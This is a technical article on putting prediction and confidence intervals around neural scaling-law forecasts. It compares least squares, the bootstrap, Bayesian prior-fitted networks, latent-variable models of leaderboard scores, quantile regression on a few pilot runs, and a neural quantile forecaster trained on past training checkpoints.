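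Estimating the floor, E, along with the other constants accounts for the uncertainty in E and makes the interval much wider. Suppose the losses themselves have a scatter of 0.01 at every size. A linear approximation gives a 95% half-width at the target of about 0.03 if the team knows E. If the team has to estimate E from the same six runs, the half-width is about 0.12, more than half of the excess loss it wants to forecast. When a few pilot runs give a narrow interval, it is often because someone fixed the floor in advance.

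Even then, the interval doesn't account for the scaling law changing outside the range of the data. The coverage of least-squares intervals can be well below the nominal level. In one simulation, 95% intervals covered only 61% of outcomes.

Least squares benefits greatly from assuming that errors are normal and have equal scatter at every scale, two assumptions that quantile regression avoids. With these assumptions, every run helps to estimate the standard deviation σ, which determines how far each quantile lies from the mean. For example, the 0.98 quantile of a normal distribution is 2.05σ above the mean, so a forecaster can estimate it without having seen a result that high.

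### The bootstrap

A scaling law with five or more constants, fitted by Huber loss, has no such simple variance formula, so researchers usually resample instead. They draw runs at random from the original set, allowing repeats, to make a new set of the same size, then refit the law to it and start again. Bryant and Liu do this 200 times for each formula and take the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the results as a 95% range.

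The ranges show how weakly the data can determine the loss floor, E. Bryant and Liu's own formula has eight constants, because it adds an overfitting term and an upper limit on loss to the Chinchilla law. Fitted to 245 of the Chinchilla runs, it gives E = 1.46, with a range from 0.42 to 1.88. On another language-model dataset of 238 runs, the range is 0 to 2.17.

Forecasts vary less than the fitted constants because fits with a lower loss floor also have a slower decline, and the two differences partly cancel within and near the range of the data. When Bryant and Liu held out the tenth of the Chinchilla runs that used the most compute, the ordinary Chinchilla law had a typical error of 0.023 in log loss, ranging from 0.016 to 0.027 across the refits.

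However, refits can agree closely and still all be wrong. Bryant and Liu also fitted the Chinchilla law to small networks trained repeatedly on the same images to classify handwritten digits. On the held-out runs that used the most compute, the law's typical error was 0.331 in the log of the loss, a factor of about 1.4. Across the 200 refits, this error varied only between 0.328 and 0.334. Resampling had hardly any effect because the runs determined the constants well. The error persisted because every refit used the same law, which had the wrong shape.

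Even with the right formula, the spread of refitted curves gives only a confidence interval, because it leaves out the scatter of a new run around the curve. Suppose the team in the example repeats each of its six pilots 100 times. The 95% confidence interval for the line at 10^23 FLOPs shrinks to ±0.36σ, but the 95% prediction interval is still ±2.0σ. The confidence interval would contain a new run only about 28% of the time.

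The standard correction is to add a randomly chosen residual to each refit's forecast before taking quantiles. This gives a prediction interval without assuming normal errors, but because the residuals all come from pilot runs, it assumes that runs at 10^23 scatter as much as runs at 10^19. Bryant and Liu use the bootstrap only for constants and average errors, and use conformal prediction for uncertainty in a predicted loss.

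With only six runs, a bootstrap resample contains about four different runs on average, and one resample in three leaves out the largest pilot, which is the run closest to the target. The resulting spread therefore mixes real uncertainty about the curve with the effect of sometimes extrapolating from further away.

The bootstrap also works with quantile regression. Resampling the runs and refitting the 0.9-quantile line each time gives a confidence interval for that quantile. The bootstrap assumes that the runs are independent draws from one population, which is only roughly true of pilot runs, because a team chooses their sizes deliberately.

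#### The Chinchilla intervals

The best-known error bars in this field turned out to be badly wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues used resampling to put intervals on the constants of the Chinchilla law. Their 80% interval was 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that describes how the best model size grows with compute.

In their 2024 replication, Besiroglu and colleagues judged the intervals implausibly narrow. They estimated that such precision would take more than 600,000 training runs, while the original team had probably done fewer than 500. Since the width of a confidence interval shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, the published intervals were, by these estimates, at least about 35 times too narrow.

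The early stopping that distorted the original constants can also explain the narrow intervals. If the fitting routine stops soon after it starts, every refit ends near the same starting point, whichever runs it receives. A bootstrap measures the stability of the whole procedure, including its faults, so a very narrow interval can mean that the procedure barely responds to the data. Readers who trusted the intervals would have ruled out the values that a proper fit to the same runs later produced.

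### A Bayesian forecast from invented curves

A Bayesian forecast can combine many formulas, whereas least squares and the bootstrap both start from a single one. It begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the curves that seem plausible before any run has finished. It then reweights each curve by how well it fits the pilot runs and averages the curves' forecasts, including the random scatter. The quantiles of the resulting posterior predictive distribution give prediction intervals.

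Bayesian forecasts are useful when the pilot results are ambiguous. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, give the example of a flat stretch of results, where the curve may have reached its floor or may still be on the initial plateau and about to fall steeply. A point fit can represent only one of these possibilities, but a Bayesian forecast can give some probability to both.

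The traditional way to compute such a forecast is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which samples possible values of the constants in proportion to their probability. It must be rerun for every new set of pilots, and it can work poorly when several separate regions of values fit the data well.

Lee and colleagues do the work in advance instead. They draw 1.6 million artificial curves from the prior, cut each in two, and train a transformer to predict the second part from the first. The network is trained to assign high probability to the points in the second part. If it is large enough and trained for long enough, its forecasts approach the true posterior predictive distribution under that prior. Training takes about 2.6 hours on one graphics processor, and the finished network can then forecast a new curve in a single pass. It outputs a probability for each of 1,000 bins, so the forecast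 can have any shape and every quantile can be read off directly.

#### What the prior allows

The artificial curves come in three types. Some fall smoothly, following one of two formulas from earlier scaling-law papers. Others fall in two to four segments separated by breaks. The third type falls, rises and falls again, a pattern known as double descent that occurs in some real networks as their size or training data grow. Each curve also has random noise, typically about 0.02 on a scale where most results lie between 0 and 1.

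Where the training curves are cut matters as much as their shapes. If a curve has only falling segments, the cut always comes after its last break, so the training set has no falling curves that suddenly change slope just after the observed part ends. Lee and colleagues chose this rule because they considered such breaks unpredictable and thought that allowing for them would make the forecasts too uncertain to be useful. The training set does include curves cut in the middle of a rise, so the network learns to predict that a rise will end.

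That choice leaves much of the risk that worries someone planning a large run out of the interval. When the pilots show a steady decline, the interval is conditional on the decline continuing without a break. In the tests on double descent, this led to the network's one clear failure among the plotted forecasts. The curve was cut off during its first fall, and the network predicted a further decline, but the curve went up.

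#### How well it did

Lee and colleagues compared the network with five formulas fitted as single curves, MCMC versions of the same formulas, and an earlier network trained on artificial learning curves. In the table, the log error is the typical difference between the logarithms of the forecast and the result. The log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability density that a forecast assigned to the actual result, so higher is better. The calibration error is the mean squared gap between the nominal level and the coverage. The best rival can differ from column to column.

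| Test curves | Log error: network / best rival | Log-likelihood: network / best rival | Calibration error: network / best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification (72) | 0.028 / 0.041 | 3.33 / 3.02 | 0.051 / 0.038 |
| Language tasks and small language models (44) | 0.019 / 0.022 | 2.77 / 2.53 | 0.115 / 0.124 |
| Language-model training runs (192) | 0.027 / 0.029 | 2.79 / 2.80 | 0.062 / 0.099 |
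| Double descent (16) | 0.034 / 0.047 | 2.57 / 1.32 | 0.083 / 0.150 |

The network had the lowest log error in all four groups. Its largest gain in log-likelihood was on double descent, a pattern that its prior included and most of the rival formulas could not represent. It was the best calibrated of the Bayesian methods in three of the four groups. On image curves, an MCMC fit was better calibrated, although its score varied widely between repeats.

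The network does best, but its calibration is still poor. The square roots of its calibration errors correspond to typical gaps of 23 to 34 percentage points between nominal level and coverage. Some of this may come from the way the score treats whole curves. A forecast that starts too high tends to stay too high, so an interval may contain nearly all the results on one curve or almost none, even when the method is calibrated over many curves. Even so, the figures give no grounds for trusting that the network's 80% intervals will contain 80% of results.

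The tests also provide little evidence about larger models. Most of the curves show how one model's performance changes as it is trained on more examples or tokens. Only the small language models and part of the double-descent group vary the size of the model, and each of those language-model curves has seven points. The artificial curves span inputs from 0.01 to 1, a factor of 100, whereas the six pilots and the target in the least-squares example span a factor of 100,000. A team with data that wide would have to train a new network on a wider range or rescale its data to fit the original range.

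#### What the prior contributes

Further experiments by Lee and colleagues show that the shape of the curves matters more than the Bayesian method. Bayesian linear regression with polynomials had a log error of 3.98 on the image curves, so its forecasts were typically off by a factor of more than 50. Better-suited general-purpose methods still had several times the network's error. These methods also produce a full distribution, but they don't give more weight to curves that fall ever more slowly.

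Broadening the prior to include rising segments raised the log-likelihood on double descent from 2.12 to 2.57 but lowered it slightly on the language curves, from 2.82 to 2.77, because those curves never rise. The team also adjusted the prior's settings by eye so that its curves resembled real ones from several fields. The good scores are therefore evidence that the network can forecast familiar kinds of curve, but weaker evidence that it can forecast a kind nobody has yet observed.

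A network trained with pinball loss at all quantile levels would produce much the same kind of output as Lee and colleagues' method, but the training data differ. Hu and colleagues' neural quantile forecaster learns from real training runs, which are limited in number but reflect how real runs behave. Lee and colleagues can generate as many curves as they like from a prior, using very little compute, so their method can forecast from very few observed points. But the coverage of its intervals depends on whether the prior could have produced the next real curve.

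A full distribution can also help researchers choose which pilot to run next. Lee and colleagues started with four observed points and repeatedly added the point where the network's prediction was most uncertain. The network's forecasts for the rest of the curve improved overall with more points.

### Borrowing from other model families

So far, the data have come from a single series of runs. Public leaderboards list scores for hundreds of models from different developers. A forecaster who has only one or two small models from a given developer can use the others to learn how scores usually rise with size. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) build prediction intervals this way in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, using 285 models and 12 benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that tests open models on the same questions.

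They sort the models into 170 families, each with a shared architecture, data sources and training procedure. A version fine-tuned to follow instructions counts as a separate family from its base model. Every model has four latent skills, meaning skills that no one measures directly but that the scores reveal: mathematics, following instructions, common-sense reasoning, and logical or linguistic reasoning. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, each skill is

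skill = family effect + b₁·log N + b₂·log D + b₃·log N·log D

The family effect captures how efficiently a developer's recipe turns resources into that skill, and it follows a normal distribution across families. The three coefficients differ between skills but are the same for every family. The estimated coefficient for mathematics is larger on tokens (0.77) than on parameters (0.43), while the one for common-sense reasoning is larger on parameters (0.84) than on tokens (0.38).

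A weighted sum of the four skills, plus a constant for the benchmark, gives a number η, and the model's average score is

m = g + (1 − g)/(1 + e^(−η))

where g is the score from guessing. Actual scores scatter around m according to a beta distribution, which cannot go below 0 or above 1. Its variance is m(1 − m)/(1 + φ), where φ is a constant for each benchmark. If φ were 99, the standard deviation would be 0.05 for a model expected to score 50% and 0.03 for one expected to score 90%. The intervals therefore narrow near the top of the scale by construction.

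#### From the model to an interval

To forecast a larger model's score, Cai and colleagues repeat a simulation many times:

1. They draw a set of coefficients from a normal distribution that represents the uncertainty in their estimates.
2. They draw a family effect that is consistent with the scores of the smaller models in the family.
3. They draw a score from the resulting beta distribution.

The 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the simulated scores are the ends of a 95% interval. The third step makes this a prediction interval for a new score and not just a range for the curve. That step corrects the same omission as adding residuals to a bootstrap.

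Cai and colleagues tested the intervals by holding out larger models from several families, including Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2 72B and Yi 1.5 34B, while keeping smaller models from the same families in the data. They report that nearly all the 95% intervals contained the observed score, which is encouraging but is not a measured coverage rate. Ten test models and 12 benchmarks give at most 120 scores, of which calibrated intervals should miss about six, so "nearly all" could describe 95% coverage or intervals that are too wide. The scores also aren't independent, since they come from only six developers' series and a wrong family effect would shift many of one model's predicted scores together.

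The extrapolation was also shorter than it looks. Llama 3 70B has almost nine times as many parameters as the 8-billion-parameter model that stayed in the data, but the dataset includes other models of about 70 billion parameters and one of 180 billion. The test therefore mainly checks whether a family follows the trend of other families at sizes they have already reached. When Cai and colleagues use the same model to plan how to divide compute between parameters and data, they cap the plan at 180 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens to stay within the range of their data.

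#### What makes the intervals wide

Cai and colleagues attribute most of the intervals' width to the beta scatter in the third step, and comparatively little to errors in the estimated coefficients. In the example with six pilots, by contrast, uncertainty about the slope dominated. Hundreds of models determine the general trend fairly well, so adding more would not narrow the intervals much. The remaining scatter includes everything about an individual model that its family, size and token count do not explain.

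Most of the intervals are tight, but those for GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MuSR (reasoning over long stories) are much wider. Scores on these two benchmarks do not rise cleanly with model size, so wide intervals are appropriate.

Quantile regression on the same leaderboard could drop the assumptions of a beta distribution and normally distributed family effects. But with only parameters and tokens as inputs, it would give the same interval to any two models with the same number of each, even if their recipes were very different. The latent-variable model can shift the interval up or down after seeing one small model from the family, and it can use that model's mathematics score to help forecast its score on a different benchmark. To do this, though, it assumes that every family gains equally from extra parameters and tokens. That assumption would fail for a developer whose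 recipe works unusually well at large sizes, and a forecaster could not detect the failure from a single small model's scores. Cai and colleagues list separate slopes for each family as future work.

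## Can quantile regression be fitted to a handful of pilot runs?

The most direct use of quantile regression would be to fit it to a team's own pilot runs. The team regresses the logarithm of each run's excess loss on the logarithm of compute, once at τ = 0.05 and once at τ = 0.95, and extends both lines to the target compute, where they bound a nominal 90% prediction interval. The small number of runs makes this difficult. Many of the laws listed in *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law papers, were fitted to 4 to 13 training runs, and most of the others to 40 to 80.

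### Each line rests on two runs

Minimising pinball loss is a linear programme, which means minimising a weighted sum under linear constraints. Koenker, in *Quantile Regression*, sets it up by splitting each run's distance from the line into a part above, u, and a part below, v, one of which is always zero at the best fit. With x for log compute and y for log excess loss, the problem is to

minimise τ·Σuᵢ + (1 − τ)·Σvᵢ, subject to a + b·xᵢ + uᵢ − vᵢ = yᵢ, uᵢ ≥ 0 and vᵢ ≥ 0

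A linear programme has a solution at a corner of the region its constraints allow, and here a corner is a line that passes through two runs. If a line touches no run, sliding it up or down changes the total loss at a constant rate until it meets one, so one of the two directions leads to a total at least as low. Pivoting the line around that run leads to a second run in the same way. More generally, Knight (2008) notes in *Asymptotics of the regression quantile basic solution under misspecification* that, under mild conditions, the fit passes through exactly as many points as it has parameters.

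Koenker illustrates this with five eighteenth-century measurements of the length of a degree of latitude. Ten lines pass through pairs of these points, but quantile regression selects only four of them across all quantile levels. The same line is fitted at every level from 0.78 to 1, so the estimated 0.8 and 0.99 quantiles are identical.

When a quantile line is fitted to ten pilot runs, the share of runs above it cannot exceed 1 − τ. At τ = 0.95 that is half a run, so no run lies above the line. Among all lines with no run above them, the fitted line is the one that is lowest at the average log compute. It is the same line for every τ above 0.9, so the nominal 90% and 99% intervals are identical.

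#### What happens at the target

Suppose a team has ten runs, evenly spaced on a log scale from 10^18 to 10^20.25 FLOPs, and wants to predict the loss at 10^23 FLOPs. From smallest to largest, the runs' excess losses differ from the true law by +0.3%, −0.4%, −1.2%, +0.6%, +1.1%, −0.3%, +0.2%, −1.0%, +0.8% and −0.1%. The upper line passes through the runs at 10^19 and 10^20, and the lower line through those at 10^18.5 and 10^19.75.

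If the excess loss of the 10^20 run were 1% higher, or 0.01 on the log scale, the upper line would still pass through the same two runs. They are one factor of ten apart, so its slope would rise by 0.01 per factor of ten. At the target, three factors of ten beyond the larger run, the line would be 0.01 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.04 higher. In general, if the two runs are g factors of ten apart and the target is h factors of ten beyond the larger one, an error in the larger run's log excess loss becomes 1 + h/g times as large at the target.

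The table compares the resulting intervals with 90% least-squares intervals for the same runs. All figures are percentage differences from the true excess loss at the target.

| Method | Original runs | After raising the 10^20 run by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression | −0.5% to −0.1% | −0.5% to +3.9% |
| Least squares | −2.6% to +3.2% | −2.5% to +4.6% |

Changing one run by 1% makes the quantile interval about eleven times as wide. The original interval is no better, because it misses the true value and is narrower at the target (0.4%) than in the middle of the data (2.2%). Its two ends would cross just below 10^24 FLOPs.

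Least squares is much steadier because it uses every pair of runs. Koenker points out that its slope is a weighted average of the slopes of the lines through each pair of points, with more weight on pairs that are further apart. With ten runs, least squares averages 45 such lines, whereas quantile regression selects one of them for each end of the interval.

Quantile regression tends to select pairs of runs that are far apart. Knight shows that in large samples with equal scatter, the chance that a given pair determines the line is proportional to the square of the distance between them. If the runs are spread evenly over a range, the selected pair is therefore 60% of the range apart on average. But with pilot runs spanning 2.25 orders of magnitude, the selected pair would still be less than a factor of ten apart in nearly a quarter of fits.

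### Coverage inside the range of the data

The interval is also too narrow at sizes the team has already tried. Suppose the ten runs are five repeats at each of two sizes. The 0.95 line then joins the highest result at one size to the highest at the other, and the 0.05 line joins the lowest results. An eleventh run at either size is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to sixth among the runs at that size, so it has a one in three chance of being the highest or lowest and falling outside the interval. The nominal 90% interval therefore has 67% coverage, whatever the distribution of the errors.

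Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, prove that some undercoverage remains in much larger samples. For a level τ above 0.5, d inputs and n data points, they find

coverage ≈ τ − (τ − 1/2)·d/n

The result holds when the true quantile is a linear function of normally distributed inputs and the noise has any smooth density. It describes the limit in which n and d both grow while d/n stays fixed at a small value. Here d excludes the intercept, so a straight line in log compute has d = 1.

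Ten pilot runs are far from that limit, so the formula is only illustrative here. For a line at τ = 0.95 with n = 10, it gives a coverage of about 0.905. If the lower line misses equally often, the nominal 90% interval covers about 81% of results. Entering log parameters and log tokens as separate inputs makes d = 2, which lowers coverage to 0.86 for one line and about 72% for the interval. Bai and colleagues prove only the one-sided result, though they expect the two-sided version to hold. Judging by the 67% in the example with repeats, even these figures are probably optimistic for ten runs, because the formula assumes enough data for many results to fall in the top 5%.

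#### Why errors in the slope lower coverage

Errors in the fitted slope are the main cause of the bias. A line with the wrong slope is too high at some scales and too low at others, and the effects on coverage don't cancel. Results become rarer further from the centre of the distribution, so raising a high quantile line adds less coverage than lowering it by the same amount removes. With normal errors, a 0.95 line that is one standard deviation too high covers 99.6% of results, and one that is one standard deviation too low covers 74%, so the average is 87% instead of 95%.

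Extrapolation lowers coverage further because a slope error grows with distance from the data. If the fitted 95th-percentile line is equally likely to be two standard deviations too high or too low at the target, average coverage there is 68%. An intercept error can raise or lower average coverage, depending on the noise distribution, but it lowers coverage when the noise is normal.

Bai and colleagues tested linear quantile regression on six real datasets at a nominal level of 90% and measured coverage of 88.6% to 90.1%. These datasets had at least 16 examples per input variable, and most had far more. A wide neural network trained on the same data had coverage of 63% to 88%. Switching to a more flexible curve would therefore be a poor way to fix the problems of a straight line.

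#### Attempts to correct the bias

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025), in *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression*, confirm that the bias is negligible when data are plentiful. In their simulations, a 0.9 line fitted to 300 data points with one input reliably missed about 10% of results, as it should, but with 90 inputs it missed more than 20%.

One correction from Gibbs and colleagues raises the nominal level until the fit has the right coverage on points left out one at a time. In their simulations, this worked up to a d/n of about 0.1. Ten runs and one input give a d/n of 0.1, but the correction can't help because every level above 0.9 gives the same line. Another correction moves the line up by a constant and refits the slope. For larger d/n, they also add a penalty that pulls slopes towards zero, which in a scaling law would pull the forecast towards no gain from extra compute.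 All their corrections are designed to give the right coverage for new cases from the same population as the data, which doesn't include a run 1,000 times larger than the pilots.

### How many runs would be enough?

Estimates of high quantiles are noisier than estimates of the median, both for a single sample and for a fitted line. If the scatter is the same at every scale, Knight's large-sample formula gives the fitted coefficients a variance proportional to τ(1 − τ)/f², where f is again the density at the quantile. With normal errors, the median line has 1.6 times the variance of the least-squares line, the 0.95 line has 4.5 times, and the 0.98 line has 8.4 times. A team would therefore need nearly three times as many runs to estimate the 0.95 line as precisely as the median line.

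That comparison assumes that the errors in the coefficients are close to normal, which is not true far out in the tail of a small dataset. *Inference for Extremal Conditional Quantile Models* (Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val, 2009) gives a rule of thumb for when the normal approximation is adequate. The number of results expected beyond the quantile, divided by the number of coefficients including the intercept, should be at least 15 to 20. For a straight line, the rule gives the following.

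| Quantile | Runs needed under the rule |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60–80 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 300–400 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 600–800 |
| 0.02 or 0.98 | 1,500–2,000 |

The rule concerns error bars on the fitted line, so a line fitted to fewer runs may still be useful, but the team would have trouble estimating its error. Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val note that the ordinary bootstrap also fails for quantiles this extreme. Resampling ten runs can never produce a result worse than the worst of the ten, so it can't show how much higher the upper line might have been. Their alternative draws smaller subsamples and rescales the results. They tested it on datasets of 500 points, and few teams train that many pilots. The original Chinchilla study, with over 400 runs, would meet the rule for the 0.9 quantile but not for the 0.95.

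### The unknown floor

All these calculations assume that the team knows the loss floor E, which it needs to calculate the excess loss, L − E. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that fitting a line to L − E takes an extremely accurate value of E, which is often unavailable until someone has fitted the full curve to L. In the paper's example of six models from Pythia, a public series of language models trained on the same data, leaving out the floor changed the fitted exponent by a factor of nearly two.

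Even a large number of runs may not determine the floor. Lourie and colleagues fitted a scaling law to separate samples of 128 small runs each. The fits agreed well near the data but diverged farther from it because their estimates of the floor varied greatly.

A wrong floor moves both ends of a quantile interval in the same direction. In the earlier example, a team that set the floor to 1.70 instead of 1.817 got a least-squares interval well below the true loss of 2.032 at 10^23 FLOPs. If the team makes the same mistake with ten pilots that lie exactly on the law, at the sizes used above, quantile regression gives an interval from 1.980 to 1.984. The team could not detect the mistake from the interval's width, which reflects only how far the pilots stray from a straight line.

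The team could instead fit a curve of the form E + A·C^(−α) to each quantile. For any fixed α this is again a linear programme, so the team can try a range of exponents and keep the one with the lowest pinball loss. But the team must then estimate three constants for each end of the interval from the same ten runs, and the two fits may give different values for the floor E.

### When quantile regression is the better choice

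With hundreds of runs, one advantage of quantile regression over least squares is that it fits each end of the interval separately, so it can follow skew in the results. Training results are often skewed because a bad learning rate can raise a model's loss a great deal, while no setting can lower it much below the best achievable value. A symmetric interval around the mean would then extend too far below the typical result and not far enough above it.

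Quantile regression is also less sensitive to outliers, at least for quantiles near the median. If a run is already above the median line, moving it higher doesn't change the line. Koenker recounts that in the 1880s the economist Francis Edgeworth compared the median and the mean for data drawn equally from two normal distributions with the same centre. The median is more precise when one distribution is more than 2.25 times as wide as the other. The spreads of carefully and carelessly tuned runs could easily differ by that much. Scaling-law papers usually handle outliers with Huber loss, which gives only a central curve. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026), on models with very low-precision weights, uses Huber loss because of outliers and because the noise varies between measurements. At τ = 0.95 with ten runs, however, quantile regression does not resist outliers, because the worst run may be one of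 the two that determine the line.

The scatter may also change with scale. Lourie and colleagues trained models with randomly chosen hyperparameters, and the share that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. Quantile lines with different slopes can represent this narrowing. But their data came from large random searches, and ten runs could not distinguish a real narrowing from an accidental one like that in the example above.

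A team with only ten runs is therefore better off with least squares or a Bayesian forecast, whose added assumptions let every run contribute to the width of the interval. To use quantile regression, the team needs data from outside its own pilots. Hu and colleagues train a single network on many past training runs, so the outcomes of those runs determine the interval width for a new one. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fits a high quantile to the benchmark scores of many released models, to track the best models at each level of compute rather than the average. A forecaster can also keep an existing scaling law, collect the errors of its past forecasts across many models or tasks, and use the quantiles of those errors to set the interval. All three approaches replace ten runs of one recipe with a larger and more varied collection, so the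 intervals are relevant only to the extent that the collection resembles the next run.

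## Can a network trained on past runs predict quantiles for a new one?

Ten pilot runs are too few for quantile regression, but developers have published thousands of checkpoints (saved copies of a model partway through training) from other runs. Hu and colleagues train a single network, NeuNeu (short for "neural neural scaling law"), on data from such checkpoints and use it to forecast quantiles for runs outside its training data. NeuNeu forecasts a model's downstream accuracy later in a run from the results so far, so a team could use it to decide whether to continue a run but not whether to start one.

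### What goes into a forecast

For each checkpoint so far, the network receives the model's accuracy on one benchmark and the gap in compute before the next checkpoint. In the training data, one unit of compute is the interval between consecutive checkpoints. The network doesn't receive the number of parameters, the number of training tokens or the total compute, so a gap of five can stand for far more arithmetic in a large model than in a small one. Hu and colleagues chose this design because total compute would fall outside the range of the training data for a larger model, while a gap of five is an ordinary input at any scale.

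Hu and colleagues also give the network the probability that the latest checkpoint assigned to each of 256,000 tokens in a sample of web text. Scaling laws usually reduce these probabilities to an average loss, but very different sets of probabilities can have the same average loss. For example, a model that gives every token a probability of 0.3 has a loss of 1.204, and so does a model that gives half the tokens a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1.

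Models split words into pieces in different ways, so Hu and colleagues combine the pieces and count each space-separated word as one token. They use probabilities instead of losses because a loss has no upper limit. The conversion also gives more weight to changes in tokens that the model already predicts well. Lowering a token's loss from 0.2 to 0.1 raises its probability by 0.086, but lowering it from 5.1 to 5.0 raises it by only 0.0006.

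An encoder then compresses the 256,000 probabilities into a vector of 512 numbers, using four convolutional layers and a linear layer. Each convolutional layer slides a set of learned weights along a list and outputs a weighted sum at each stop. The weights cover 64 neighbouring entries and move 16 entries between stops, so each layer shortens the list by a factor of about 16. After the fourth layer, four positions remain with 64 numbers at each, and the linear layer turns these 256 numbers into the final vector. During training the encoder receives random stretches of the text, so it has to rely on patterns that do not depend on where a stretch begins.

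### One forecast, step by step

Hu and colleagues give the example of a model that scores 0.5 on a benchmark and 0.6 after one more unit of compute. A team might want to know its score after five more units.

1. The encoder turns the latest checkpoint's token probabilities into one vector.
2. The program pairs each accuracy with the gap that follows it, which gives (0.5, 1) and (0.6, 5). The last gap sets how far ahead to forecast. Linear layers turn each pair into a vector of 512 numbers, half for the accuracy and half for the gap.
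3. A transformer with six layers processes these three vectors along with a fourth, the CLS token, which carries no data of its own and serves to collect the result. In every layer, each vector can draw on all the others.
4. A linear layer turns the final CLS vector into five numbers, which are the forecasts for the 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 quantiles.

The median is the point forecast, and the outer two quantiles bound an 80% prediction interval. To get a forecast ten units ahead, the team changes the last gap from 5 to 10 and runs the network again. Repeating this for many gaps produces a band over the rest of the run. The 80% applies to each point on the band separately, so the chance that the whole curve stays inside is below 80%.

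Training minimises the sum of the pinball losses at the five levels. Suppose the network outputs the forecasts below and the model then scores 0.70.

| Level | Forecast | Pinball loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.0080 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.0125 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.0100 |
| 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.0025 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.0040 |
| Sum | | 0.0370 |

Because the five levels are fixed, a team that wants a 90% or 95% interval would have to retrain the network. The last layer also doesn't stop the quantiles from crossing.

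NeuNeu has 19.5 million parameters and makes a forecast in a few seconds on a laptop processor. Recording the token probabilities adds little work, since developers already calculate them for the average loss.

### The training data

The runs come from *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), a public collection built to study how well results from small models predict which pretraining data will work best in a larger one. It contains 1,050 models trained on 25 text corpora at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination. All the models have a target of 100 tokens per parameter and learning rates set by the same rules.

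Hu and colleagues train on six sizes from 90 million parameters up, 24 of the corpora and one seed, which makes 144 runs. Each checkpoint has scores on 66 tasks, so there are 9,504 accuracy curves. Each curve provides many training examples, because the program can cut it at any checkpoint and use any later one as the target. With 30 checkpoints, there are 435 such pairs per curve, or about four million in total.

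The program also drops each past accuracy with a probability of 40% and adds its gap to the preceding one. This prepares the network for missing or unevenly spaced checkpoints. But it adds no runs, so the millions of examples still come from 144 runs with much the same recipe.

Nine of the 66 tasks are separate benchmarks, but the other 57 appear to be the subjects of a single benchmark, MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Averaging the paper's per-benchmark errors with a weight of 57 for MMLU and 1 for each of the others reproduces its overall averages to within 0.01 percentage points. MMLU therefore has 86% of the weight in any average over tasks.

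### Tests on 18 new runs

For each test run, the network receives the accuracies from the first 20% and forecasts the remaining 80%.

| Test | Runs | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| New seed | 6, from 90 million to 1 billion parameters | The random seed |
| Withheld corpus | 6, at the same sizes | The corpus, C4, a filtered collection of web pages |
| Other model families | 5 Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and OLMo-Hybrid-7B | Corpus, model size and architecture |

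The new-seed test is the easiest, because for each test run the training data include a run with the same corpus and size. Most of the test runs are also short, because Magnusson and colleagues stopped repeat runs of models with fewer than 1 billion parameters after 25% of the planned compute. In five of the six, the first 20% of the run therefore ends at 5% of a full-length run, and the last forecast is for the 25% mark.

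The other model families are a harder test. OLMo-Hybrid-7B mixes attention layers with recurrent ones, so it isn't a standard transformer. The largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, took about 2×10^22 FLOPs to train, roughly 30 times as much as the largest run in DataDecide. But the network starts from that model's own scores over the first fifth of its run, which alone took about 4×10^21 FLOPs, rather than from smaller models.

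Hu and colleagues also retrained the network without 13 randomly chosen tasks and then tested it on them. The error fell slightly and remained lower than that of logistic laws fitted to those tasks. The network can make predictions for a new task because it uses no task label, whereas a logistic law needs a separate fit for each task. However, a random draw of 13 tasks would include about 11 MMLU subjects on average, and dozens of other MMLU subjects would remain in the training data. The result is therefore weaker evidence of how well the network would predict performance on an unfamiliar kind of benchmark.

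### Errors compared with point fits

The main baseline is the logistic law, which converts average loss into accuracy. Hu and colleagues fit one logistic curve per task to the training runs, then predict accuracy from the true average loss at each future checkpoint, which nobody would know in practice. They also use the true loss with a "broken" scaling law, a more flexible curve whose slope can change partway.

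Another alternative is LC-PFN, a transformer that works on the same principle as Lee and colleagues' Bayesian forecaster. *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2023) describes training it on 10 million artificial learning curves. AutoML, the group that released it, says it supports only increasing curves. This is a limitation here because accuracy on some tasks levels off or falls.

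The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points of accuracy. All the averages except those for the full 66 tasks (1.99 and 3.56) can be calculated from the per-benchmark errors.

| Method | Information about the new run | MMLU | Nine other benchmarks | All 66 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score in the training data | None | 3.87 | 5.72 | 4.12 |
| Logistic law | True future loss | 3.57 | 3.56 | 3.56 |
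| Broken scaling law | True future loss | 4.00 | 3.47 | 3.93 |
| LC-PFN | Early accuracies | 3.81 | 2.98 | 3.70 |
| NeuNeu | Early accuracies and token probabilities | 2.02 | 1.78 | 1.99 |

NeuNeu's error is 44% lower than the logistic law's. It has the lowest error on every benchmark except BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where the broken scaling law does slightly better. An error of two points is respectable given how much results vary between repeated runs. Magnusson and colleagues found that, at 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation between seeds can be as high as two points. With that much variation, even a forecast that exactly matched the average over seeds would have a mean absolute error of about 1.6 points.

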